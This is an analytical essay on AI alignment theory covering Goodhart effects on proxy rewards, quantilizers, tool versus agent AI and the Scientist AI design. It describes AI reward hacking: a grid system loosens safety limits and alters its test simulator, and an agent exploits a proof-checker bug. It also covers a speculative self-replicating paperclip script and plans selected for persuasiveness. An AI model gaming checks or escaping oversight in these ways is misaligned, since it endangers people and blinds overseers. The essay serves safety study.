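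The 2.3 million bits are not obviously too many, since they amount to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If the designer supplies them by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit. Someone making a choice every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need over two years, which a large company could easily pay for. But the figure is only a minimum, and the theorem doesn't show that a proxy with that many bits would be safe.

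Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger. In their example, an AI system writes and runs software for a business. A single outcome is the full record of everything the system will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. A sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of these outcomes.

The paper describes such a system working on the software that controls an energy grid. If the system does nothing, the grid runs as well as it does today. Random actions would probably do little harm either, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. In the example, the system's proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score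 improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer who foresaw this trick could forbid it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

### What the bound assumes about values

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people dislike one blackout would then not help predict whether they dislike a second one that starts a minute later. Human values are clearly not like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

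Their second theorem lets a system generalise to some extent. It groups outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the chance of reaching the most attainable cell. They argue that this may be no greater than the chance of reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, either everything in a cell is attainable or nothing is, so the cell's size doesn't affect the chance of reaching it.

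At the opposite extreme, suppose a cell contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 99.995%, and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Real cases must lie between these extremes. Since the formula uses the most attainable cell, one broad category that is attainable almost everywhere is enough to make the bound weak. "Things stay roughly as they are" may well be such a category, although nobody would build a superintelligence to achieve it.

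The number of bits needed also has a ceiling, because a proxy can't contain more information about the true reward than the true reward does. If Yudkowsky's upper guess of a billion bits (125 megabytes) for a complete human morality is anywhere near right, that many bits would specify the true reward in full, and a requirement of millions of terabytes must be wrong. The larger figure comes from treating the value of each outcome as a separate fact, so that no description can be shorter than a list of every value. A morality that fits inside a human head must have a shorter description. But that description would help only a system that already understood concepts such as "injury" and "consent", so the difficulty might lie in conveying the concepts correctly rather than in the number of bits.

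The theorems make two further assumptions about the designer. One is that the designer knows nothing about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. But a grid engineer knows a lot about which outcomes are possible and could leave out contingencies that will never arise. The assumption is more realistic when the system is a superintelligence that finds strategies no engineer had considered.

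The other assumption is that the designer fixes the objective in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system might do better if it kept learning what people want while it worked, and their theorems don't rule this out.

### A railway junction with one wrong number

Another approach is to ask how accurate a proxy must be to exclude disaster. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who test an AI system's values against human values and release it if the two are close enough. In their smallest example, the system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. A turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

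| Outcome | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system's values are exactly right for three of the four outcomes, but the outcome it misjudges is now its favourite.

To model increasing power, the paper uses what it calls a Boltzmann optimiser. Each outcome *x* starts with some probability *p(x)*. The optimiser multiplies this by e<sup>k g(x)</sup>, where *g(x)* is the system's value for the outcome and *k* is the optimising power, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

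new probability of x = p(x) e<sup>k g(x)</sup> / (the sum of p(y) e<sup>k g(y)</sup> over all outcomes y).

The Outcome Pump did the same thing when its user entered a sliding scale.

If all four outcomes start out equally likely, expected human value is 0.5 at power 0. It falls to about 0.26 at power 10, where the chance of a crash is 70%, and to 0.006 at power 50, where a crash is almost certain. If the table had contained the correct values, expected human value would have risen to 0.87 at power 10.

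The paper's theorems generalise the example. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation for it drives human value to its lowest possible level, regardless of the starting probabilities and the type of optimiser. If the number of outcomes is finite and people consider none of them perfect, some catastrophic proxy will pass any test that tolerates a mistake about even one outcome. At the junction, being right about three quarters of the outcomes therefore isn't enough. With twenty switches, the test would have to guarantee that the system is right about all of the more than a million possible settings. The requirement is looser if people regard many outcomes as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about every one of those as well.

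In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any such test, even one requiring that the system's values almost never differ from human values by more than a tiny amount. The proof starts with the true value function and adds a very thin spike at the worst outcome. If the spike is thin enough, random sampling will almost never hit it, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will reach that outcome.

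The paper also takes up Neth's point about proxies that leave nothing out. These proxies increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently from the way people do. For example, a restaurant's system might be scored on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. One such proxy scores highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

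In general, these proxies can reduce human value to that of the worst outcome on the frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. How bad that outcome is depends on the frontier; in the restaurant example, customers would still get something to eat.

### How likely a catastrophic proxy is

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, which is a much weaker claim than that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues themselves call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

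The junction shows how large the gap can be. Suppose we pick one of the four outcomes at random and replace the system's value for it with a random number between 0 and 1. The system then ranks the crash highest only if the crash is the outcome picked (one chance in four) and its new value is above 0.9 (one chance in ten). Each proxy made this way is right about at least three outcomes, and only one in forty is catastrophic.

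The odds get worse as the number of outcomes grows, if the mistakes are independent. Suppose a million bad outcomes each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of scoring higher than the best good one. About a hundred of them will, so the top-scoring outcome is almost certainly bad. But a system that has learned that collisions are bad may apply this to every collision, so that none gets a high score. The danger therefore depends on whether a system's mistakes are independent or follow from a few general concepts, much as the number of bits depended on whether the value of each outcome was a separate fact.

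General concepts can also fail. If a system has learned that collisions are bad but misunderstands what counts as a collision, it will be wrong about a whole class of outcomes. Estimating how likely this is would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest modelling training as favouring simple functions, but the estimate would depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

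### Stopping short of the maximum

All of these disasters happen at high optimising power, which suggests using less of it. Marklund and colleagues call their theorem about this Goldilocks' law. They consider a system whose choices stay close to a spread of the best uninformed policies, instead of one that simply takes the policy with the highest score. A setting called optimisation pressure determines how far the system may move away from that spread. With no pressure, it is as useless and harmless as before. According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some amount of pressure with which the system does better than that, provided that some of the uninformed policies are better than others. In effect, the system uses its rough proxy to choose among harmless policies.

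This is again a theorem about existence. It doesn't say that light pressure improves results for every proxy, and at the junction with four equally likely outcomes it doesn't, since expected human value falls from the start. The result changes if the starting probabilities come from competent people. Suppose human signallers send both trains straight on half the time, turn only train 2 30% of the time, turn only train 1 almost 20% of the time, and cause a crash one time in 10,000. The same faulty proxy then gives these results:

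| Optimising power | Expected human value, equal start | Expected human value, signallers' start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.87 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.17 |

The proxy is right about the outcomes that signallers normally produce, so moderate optimisation makes them choose the best one more often. Crashes are so rare at the start that making them likely takes much more power. But starting from human behaviour only postpones crashes, and at power 100 the chance of one is about 81%.

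A *quantilizer* puts a firm limit on this. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a set of actions with known probabilities, such as the things people normally do. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, where the actions keep their original relative probabilities. Taylor's abstract gives the example of a system that maximises its winnings on the stock market and doesn't care whether it accidentally crashes the market. A quantilizer that chose from the top tenth of human traders' strategies would probably pick something profitable and fairly ordinary.

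No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was at the start. If *q* is a tenth, the quantilizer at the junction causes a crash one time in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and otherwise sends both trains straight on. Expected human value is about 0.90, close to the best possible. This quantilizer is an Outcome Pump with the yes-or-no wish "a score in the top tenth", and it has the same limit on how much likelier it can make a disaster.

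The limit only helps if harmful actions were already rare enough. Over 10,000 pairs of trains, this quantilizer would cause about ten crashes where the signallers would have caused one. If *q* were one in a thousand, it would crash one pair in ten, and if *q* were one in ten thousand, it would crash every pair. Whoever chooses *q* therefore needs some idea of how often people do something terrible that happens to score well.

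Cross and colleagues see quantilizers as a promising alternative to systems that maximise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects them, along with "satisficers", which take the first action whose value exceeds some threshold. It argues that both would restrict all of a system's planning and execution and significantly reduce its performance, and it expects that their benefits won't justify that loss.

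How much performance a quantilizer loses depends on the task. It loses almost nothing when routing trains, because people already do this well. But if only one in a billion of the plans people might try would cure ageing, a quantilizer will rarely pick one unless *q* is about one in a billion. The limit then allows disasters to become a billion times likelier, so ambitious wishes lose most of the protection, as they did with the pump.

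Companies already limit optimisation in milder ways. Marklund and colleagues mention penalties that keep a language model close to its original version during further training, and stopping the training early. Both methods require someone to decide how much optimisation is enough. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore accept a principled limit. Their premise seems right for the junction, where the results at powers 10 and 50 are nearly the same and give no indication of what happens at 100. But not knowing where optimisation becomes harmful also makes it hard to decide where to set the limit.

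Neth considers a simpler rule, which is to optimise until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. Nobody has to measure value exactly, but people do have to notice the decline, connect it to the system and still be able to switch the system off. Delayed effects could easily hide the decline until it is too late.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a stronger guarantee for a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals. If the proxy always tracks the attributes that matter most at the moment, each step is an improvement, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. Neth replies that the person would need to know how much every attribute currently matters, and that people use proxies because they can't measure that.

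### Whether the proofs need an agent

All three mathematical models describe an agent or a robot, but their proofs probably do not need one. The proofs seem to require only that some procedure selects an output because its outcome scores highly, and that someone or something then carries it out. This is an inference from the form of the proofs, and none of the papers makes this claim.

This is clearest in the model by Cross and colleagues, who define an optimiser as any rule that shifts probability towards high-scoring outcomes as its power increases. The Outcome Pump with a sliding scale fits that definition, though it has no mind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat their robot as a black box and assume little about it except that it keeps increasing the proxy until the proxy can go no higher.

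Marklund and colleagues' model comes closer to requiring an agent, because its system knows its environment and picks a policy for its expected outcome. A machine that both picks the policy and carries it out is an agent in the ordinary sense. But the proof depends only on which policy somebody carries out. A program that searches through plans and prints the one with the highest expected score would produce the same outcomes if a person always followed that plan, even if the program were switched off after printing it. The theorem stops applying if the person sometimes rejects the plan, because the policy carried out is then no longer always the one with the highest score.

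Selection alone can exploit a faulty score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) discusses "best-of-*n*", a common method in which a language model writes *n* answers and a separate program returns the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, and Wahi notes that nothing in the process has to understand the flaw in the score. If some flawed answers score very well, a larger *n* makes it more likely that the model will write one of them.

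*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the selection step just filters candidate answers with a safety check and sorts the rest by score. Of all candidates, 39% are safe and pass the check, 60% fail it, and 1% are unsafe but pass anyway. The safe answers score much better on average, but the scores of the unsafe ones vary far more, so a few get very high scores by luck. A random choice among the answers that pass would be unsafe 2.5% of the time. Choosing the highest score instead gives an unsafe answer roughly 14% of the time with 100 candidates, 69% with 1,000, and nearly always with 10,000.

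The theorems of Marklund and colleagues apply only to objectives that score what an answer does to the world, not the answer itself. They contrast these with objectives that judge actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would have done. The theorems therefore don't cover a system that imitates people, even if it acts on its own all day. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens with systems that companies train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for good results) and then stop updating before release. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising a score when people use it, though it might still behave as if it were.

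## A tool that prints plans and never acts

If a disaster requires someone to carry out the highest-scoring plan, an obvious precaution is to have the machine find plans and leave people to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. Karnofsky complained that the institute wrote as if every advanced AI would be an agent, although nearly all the software he knew of worked differently.

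His main example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program isn't trying to get the driver to accept the route, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that would also score well. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking any of them. If so, programmers can replace an agent's execution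 step with a display step.

He contrasted this tool, which has no aims, with the oracles that the institute had discussed, which he understood as agents in a box with aims that their makers hoped to control. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to display the result in a deliberately deceptive way. This is a large concession, because a wish that leaves something out leads to the same ranking error.

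Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He said it could treat its data as fixed and print a suggestion about what else to collect. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe agents, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

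### The trouble with displaying a plan

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds simple only in English. A program that shows the user a plan needs some way of working out what the user wants, a model of the world, a method of finding good plans without trying them all, and a way of explaining them, none of which Karnofsky had specified.

Google Maps's plans are easy to explain because drivers already know what a road is. Yudkowsky contrasted it with Deep Blue, the chess computer, where the full explanation for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced tool might print a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell from reading it whether the protein would fold as predicted.

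Users would soon demand plans they could understand, so the tool would have to score explanations too. If it chose the explanation that led to the best outcome by its own measure, it might choose a false one. If it chose the one that made the user's beliefs most accurate, it might favour a forecast that came true because the user had read it.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written about oracles, considered a tool asked to prevent human suffering. He pointed out that real plans would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and typing a certain series of commands, rather than clear options like "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases". Nobody could tell from the steps which plan ended in a cure, so choosing safely would depend on how the plans were summarized.

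Suppose the tool rates a summary by whether people in the future would agree that it was good. Depending on how the programmers define agreement, a plan to kill everyone could rank first with the summary "cure all humans". People couldn't train the tool by choosing the better summaries either, because they wouldn't know what the plans really did. They could train it on toy problems, but that wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affected the whole world. Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries was nearly the entire problem.

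He did find a real difference between tools and agents. An agent could start on a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the population. People following the same plan would become suspicious and stop by the second killing at the latest. The plan would fail, so a tool that took this into account wouldn't recommend it. But such a tool would favour plans that people don't want to stop until it is too late.

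How serious this is depends on what the tool predicts. A programmer can have it score each plan by what would happen *if people carried it out* or by what would happen *if the tool printed it*. With the first method, a horrifying plan can rank first, but people can see it and reject it. With the second, a horrifying plan scores badly because nobody would act on it, and plans that people would accept rank highest. The tool then selects for persuasiveness even though it has no desire to persuade. Karnofsky's description fits the first method better. A commenter on his proposal noted that the prediction step raises such questions for tools as well as agents.

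Both critics saw some merit in the proposal. Yudkowsky accepted that it might turn out to be the right one, and that passing plans through people has some benefit, though he had not managed to say precisely what. Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than an unconfined agent.

### The best of a million plans

These arguments concern how a tool presents its plans. Even if every summary is honest, the tool can still rank the wrong plan first.

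Suppose a dry region asks for the cheapest reliable water supply over the next ten years, and a tool compares a million plans. The scores for the plans' ordinary merits are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A hundred of the plans also contain a hidden disaster. They take some of their water from an underground reservoir that will collapse in year fifteen and ruin the farmland above it. Because the score covers only the first ten years, the cheap water adds ten points to each of these plans and the collapse subtracts nothing.

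A plan picked at random would be disastrous only once in 10,000 times, but the top-ranked plan would be disastrous 99.997% of the time. With so many harmless plans, the best of them will score almost exactly 100. A disastrous plan beats that if its ordinary merits earn it more than 90 points, which is true of one in ten. A harmless plan comes first only if all hundred disastrous plans earn less than 90 points this way, and the chance of that is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 38,000.

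The result depends on how much the disaster adds to the score:

| Points added by the hidden disaster | Chance that the top-ranked plan is disastrous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 99.997% |

If the disaster instead lowered a plan's score by even a tenth of a point, a disastrous plan would almost never rank first. As in the formal results on proxies, selection becomes dangerous when causing harm frees up something that counts toward the score.

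An agent and a tool that scored plans the same way would rank the same plan first. The chance of harm is the chance that this plan is disastrous, multiplied by the chance that somebody carries it out. If nobody can interrupt the agent, the chance that the plan is carried out is one. A tool lets people lower that chance, but it doesn't by itself make the plan less likely to be disastrous.

How much people can reduce the risk of choosing a disastrous plan depends on how well they spot the flaw. On average, ten disastrous plans will outrank every harmless one, so the top ten may all contain the same mistake. If a reviewer reads down the list, accepts the first plan that seems harmless, and spots each disaster 90% of the time, the reviewer will still accept a disastrous plan 63% of the time, because there are about ten chances to miss one. At 99%, this falls to 9.5%, and at 99.9% to 1%.

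Good reviewers therefore make a big difference, but review has to improve as the tool's search gets stronger. If a more capable tool searches ten million plans and the same proportion are disastrous, there will be a thousand disastrous plans, and about a hundred of them will outrank the harmless ones. The reviewer who spots 99% of disasters will then let at least one through 63% of the time, up from 9.5%.

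A reviewer who rejects nine plans in a row for ruining the same reservoir would also realise that the score was faulty and have somebody correct it. This may be the greatest advantage of a tool that displays alternatives. People lose it if the tool scores the effects of *printing* a plan, because the plans that reviewers would reject then drop down the list, and the reviewers see only those whose flaws they would miss. The first plan looks fine, so they have no reason to suspect the score.

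### A script for more paperclips

A language model doesn't usually rank a million plans when someone asks it a question. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story with commentary by a writer who goes by Veedrac, argues that the danger doesn't require an explicit search of this kind. The main character has built an extremely capable text predictor and taken care not to make it an agent. It has no wants and no memory from one use to the next. Each run is limited to what a person could think through in about ten seconds. The predictor has no information about what day it is or whom it is working for.

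The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model prints a short script that the user could run from the command line. The script would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to implement each idea, and run whatever code came back.

The model produced the script without any desire for this outcome. It had learned to continue text the way a smart and helpful assistant would, and such an assistant might know that a language model can write code. Its command for querying itself was a guess, because it had no information about how the user was running it. Yet the script is a simple agent, with a goal, a routine for pursuing it, and a text predictor that supplies the intelligence.

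In the story, the user has read about AI safety and doesn't run the script. Veedrac then describes what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one query might have produced code to track the remaining time, and another a new version of the script that could modify itself. Copies might then have spread across the local computers. One branch would have started saving its results in a database, become better organised than the others and shut them down. By the end, a large system of programs would have been working ruthlessly towards more paperclips, although the model at its centre was no smarter than before.

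Veedrac writes that an agent "merely actualizes this danger", but concedes that a non-agent has a real advantage because the user can hold back more easily. Declining to run the code was easy, and it would not have been if an intelligent agent had been working to get the user to run it.

But the user's next requests don't go much better. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling another model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-replicating machines that anyone with the right instructions could turn into a weapon. If the user limits it to improving existing technology, it improves computers, and then somebody else builds a dangerous AI. Veedrac blames this on "optimality", meaning being very good at general tasks. Some things that work extremely well are dangerous, and a model that gives better answers finds more of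 them.

The first half of the story is convincing because it assumes little. People do ask models for code, and a program that calls a model repeatedly is often a good answer. The escalation is much more speculative, since each stage has to work without anyone noticing, and most programs fail in more ordinary ways. The concession also applies to only one careful user. If a million people received such a script and 999 in every 1,000 deleted it, a thousand would still run it.

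### The death ray

An analogy from the same year goes further. An eccentric employer tells an engineer to blow up Jupiter with a beam fired from a cavern under a volcano, through a long tunnel to the surface. The beam comes from a crystal, and striking the crystal harder makes the beam enormously more powerful but also changes its direction in ways the engineer can only partly predict.

After some experiments at low power, the engineer can predict the beam's direction at the next setting with 97% confidence. At full power the beam is still slightly off, grazes the tunnel wall and destroys the Earth. A weaker beam hits Jupiter but doesn't destroy it, which disappoints the employer. Shielding fails; an emergency switch also fails, because the beam kills the engineer before they can perceive the misfire.

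The analogy's author applies this to any sufficiently powerful AI system, whether or not it is an agent. Such a system can rewrite part of the world to match a specification. On this view, it will accidentally kill everyone unless its makers deliberately aim it exactly right from the start.

The analogy assumes that a small error in aim causes total destruction rather than slight damage. It also assumes that nothing weak enough to be safe is strong enough to be useful, which is true of blowing up Jupiter but perhaps not of designing a vaccine. The author admits that the analogy doesn't prove these points and that someone could reasonably dispute them. The analogy also leaves no time between aiming the beam and firing it, whereas people can argue about a printed plan for a year before anyone acts on it.

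A defender of the analogy could reply that a superintelligence's most valuable plans are the ones people can't evaluate, so reading them first would provide little protection. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much people can check.

### What people can check

Many answers are far easier to check than to find. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube to show that a superhuman planner would need to do original research. Researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that could solve any position in at most twenty moves. But anyone with a cube can check a twenty-move solution in a minute, without knowing how the program found it.

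Mathematics now provides much more impressive examples. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced in a single batch. Many of them are formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a reader who understands a theorem's statement doesn't have to trust the system that proved it. This is very close to what Karnofsky wanted, at a level of ability that few people expected in 2012.

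Most plans are harder to check than proofs because people care about more than whether a plan achieves its stated aim. Engineers can test whether a well produces water, but to establish that the plan has no terrible side effects, they would need to predict everything else it might do, including any damage to the reservoir or farmland fifteen years later. People can misuse a proof, but they can check that it is correct without predicting its effects.

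The check can also contain a mistake. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivially easy one, and others copied the trick. A tool that generated proofs and submitted them to the same checker could exploit the bug with no agent involved, if enough of its proofs happened to trigger it.

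People can check practical plans in stages. They can build one well, watch the water table for several years, and then decide about the rest. This restores the intermediate checks that Wiener considered essential, and nobody has to understand the whole plan. But it is slow, and it can't reveal a harm that begins only when the project reaches full size. It also rules out any plan that must be done all at once, which may include some of the best ones.

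### Drexler's case against wanting

Eric Drexler gives a broader defence of powerful AI that people direct in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He had already criticised the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single goal-directed mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks this habit comes from biology. Evolution kept the organisms that survived and reproduced, so every intelligent creature anyone had met before AI cared about its own survival. AI training instead keeps whatever settings perform best on a task, and the system's own survival usually isn't part of that task.

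Drexler therefore expects what he calls *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role and has no continuing project of its own. He notes that the usual argument about AI seeking power and resources applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that only reason about them. Boudry similarly writes in *What Does AI Want?* that language models will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything.

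Drexler also describes how to organise such systems for very large projects. Some draw up alternative plans, which he regards as information, not commitments. Others criticise the plans from several points of view and help people choose. Separate systems carry out the chosen tasks with limited authority and resources, and others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Companies and governments already divide work in roughly this way. Drexler argues that greater intelligence helps at every stage, so people don't have to give up capability to keep control.

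This improves on Karnofsky's tool by including action but dividing it into limited parts. It also provides for independent criticism, which would help the reviewers of the water plans if the critics used a different score from the planners. Critics that used the same ten-year score would not flag the collapse in year fifteen.

Drexler doesn't claim that his approach removes all risk. He grants that reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in the training data, or economic pressure could produce systems that behave as if they want to survive. His main worry is that developers select AI systems for pleasing people, and that systems that are very good at this could damage people's judgement and independence. He gives the example of social media algorithms, which did what their makers had selected them to do and caused harm anyway. So although he rejects the usual story of AI with its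 own agenda, he still expects danger from systems that successfully optimise a measure people chose. His argument gives good reasons to doubt that a planning tool would fight its users, but the tool's top-ranked plan could still be just as dangerous.

### Why tools turn into agents

Even if a pure tool is fairly safe, people may turn it into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents are more useful economically because they can act without waiting for a person. They also become more intelligent because they can choose what to look up, which software to use and what data to collect next. Gwern considers reinforcement learning the least bad way to learn to control something complex, though a terrible way to learn something complex from scratch. Gwern therefore expects anyone who sticks to tools to lose to competitors who use agents.

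Karnofsky had argued that software naturally works by advising people. Yudkowsky answered that most software doesn't, and that people notice the advisory kind because it is more visible to them. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and a trading program that has to place orders within microseconds can't wait for a person to approve them. Designers leave people out when human input isn't worth the trouble of getting it.

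The history of language models supports Gwern. According to a comment in *AGI isn't just a technology*, someone connected OpenAI's model to a command line within a few weeks in June 2020 and tried to make it autonomous. Internet access and plugins followed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that companies are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Companies could start with a harness around a text predictor and didn't need a new kind of model.

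A tool may even recommend that it be made an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest of them, so the best plan may include putting it in charge. The tool can suggest this without any ambition, as the text predictor did when it printed its script.

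A tool can also become an agent without any access to the world. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) classes an oracle as agentic if it has either of two capabilities. One is access to an environment such as files or the web. The other is control over how it pursues a goal, which includes breaking a problem into parts, judging partial results, revising its plan and deciding when to stop. Planning tools need much of this second capability to answer hard questions. By this definition, a system could be an agent even if a person carried out every action it recommended.

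In 2023, Soares gave another reason to expect tools to become more like agents. He argued that performing well on long tasks goes together with behaviour that looks like wanting. Difficult projects meet unforeseen obstacles, and a system that succeeds anyway has to notice each one, get around it and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting in a behavioural sense and makes no claim about feelings. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

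The arithmetic of long plans lends this some support. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, and each has a 5% chance of a surprise that makes the rest of the plan useless. A printed plan would then work to the end only about once in 170 attempts. Including a response to every possible surprise would make the plan unmanageably long, so whoever runs the project would have to replan about five times on average.

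But the user could be the one who keeps returning to the target. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that someone could ask at each point which action would now best achieve X. The same system would answer just as well about Y, so its users could change what it was working towards by changing the question. The user and tool together pursue X persistently, though the tool alone has no lasting preference. Arguments that an AI will resist correction usually depend on its users being unable to change its aims in this way.

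Christiano's objection seems right about what is possible. Soares's argument is stronger as a prediction of what people will build, because a few lines of code could ask the same question after every surprise faster than a person could. Once somebody writes that code, the combined system keeps steering towards X for as long as it runs, even though the model inside it still has no preference between X and Y. The need for replanning doesn't establish Soares's separate claim that a system trained to overcome obstacles may end up pursuing something other than what its makers intended.

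Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could in theory be superintelligent without being an agent. They expect strong pressure against this, because human feedback is slow and expensive, and they think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous. They also question how clear the distinction between agents and non-agents is. In their view, a language model that answers questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text, though it has less control than one that can act directly. If it aims to reduce its future errors, it even has an incentive to influence what people ask.

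One response is to enforce the distinction between tools and agents by law. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, a post signed "Steve", grants that agents would be more useful but argues that competition is a reason to stop at oracles. Any safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival, so at some point people have to agree not to build the rival. A rule that advanced AI may only "output pixels onto a screen" is easier to state and inspect than a rule about how cautious an agent must be. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestricted agent than to remove the restrictions from an existing agent. Steve later added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects the author's thinking.

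The rule doesn't cover what people do with the pixels. One commenter replied that people who are technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, especially where reacting faster is an advantage. An official who approves a thousand recommendations a day satisfies the rule but isn't reviewing plans in Karnofsky's sense.

Another response is to make tools that people prefer to agents. *What, if not agency?* (2025) calls this "co-agency" and compares it to a robotic suit that turns its wearer into a superhero, rather than a robot superhero that fixes everything alone. Such tools might reduce demand for autonomous systems in work that people enjoy or want to control, but they are less likely to do so in high-speed trading.

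Work on better tools can also increase the danger from later agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024) argues that if people are going to build agents anyway, those agents will be able to use whatever planning tools already exist, so better tools will make the first influential agents more capable. The essay therefore considers whether people should slow down work on planning tools and speed up work on agents, so that agents arrive while the available plans are still fairly weak.

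## A predictor built to have no goals: the Scientist AI proposal

Karnofsky never specified how his tool would work inside, and Yudkowsky criticized the proposal for that. The most detailed attempt to specify such a system is the Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a very intelligent system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer route to superhuman science and as a check on the agents that other people build. An overview by Fornasiere and colleagues followed in March 2026. A few months later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added formal definitions and a safety theorem.

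The Scientist AI proposal centres on a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the program returns 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but for which words come next. It can rate "the Earth is flat" as a likely sentence on a flat-Earth forum even though the statement is false.

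### Turning text into evidence

Training a neutral predictor on ordinary text poses two problems. The predictor can pick up the goal-seeking habits of the people who wrote the text, and much of what they wrote is false.

LawZero's remedy is *contextualisation*, which means rewriting the training data to attribute claims to their sources. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven mathematics stay as plain facts. Every other claim becomes a record of who said it and when. For example, the false claim that the Sun goes round the Earth becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this.

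The truth of the claim is then something the system has to infer from the records, using Bayes' rule:

P(claim is true, given that the source made it) = P(source makes it if true) × P(true) / P(source makes it).

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. A careful laboratory would publish it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so publication raises the probability to 90%. If a pressure group would publish the claim either way, its posts leave the probability at 50%, however many there are. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would start repeating it, while a model trained on contextualised data would mostly learn more about the people who write such claims.

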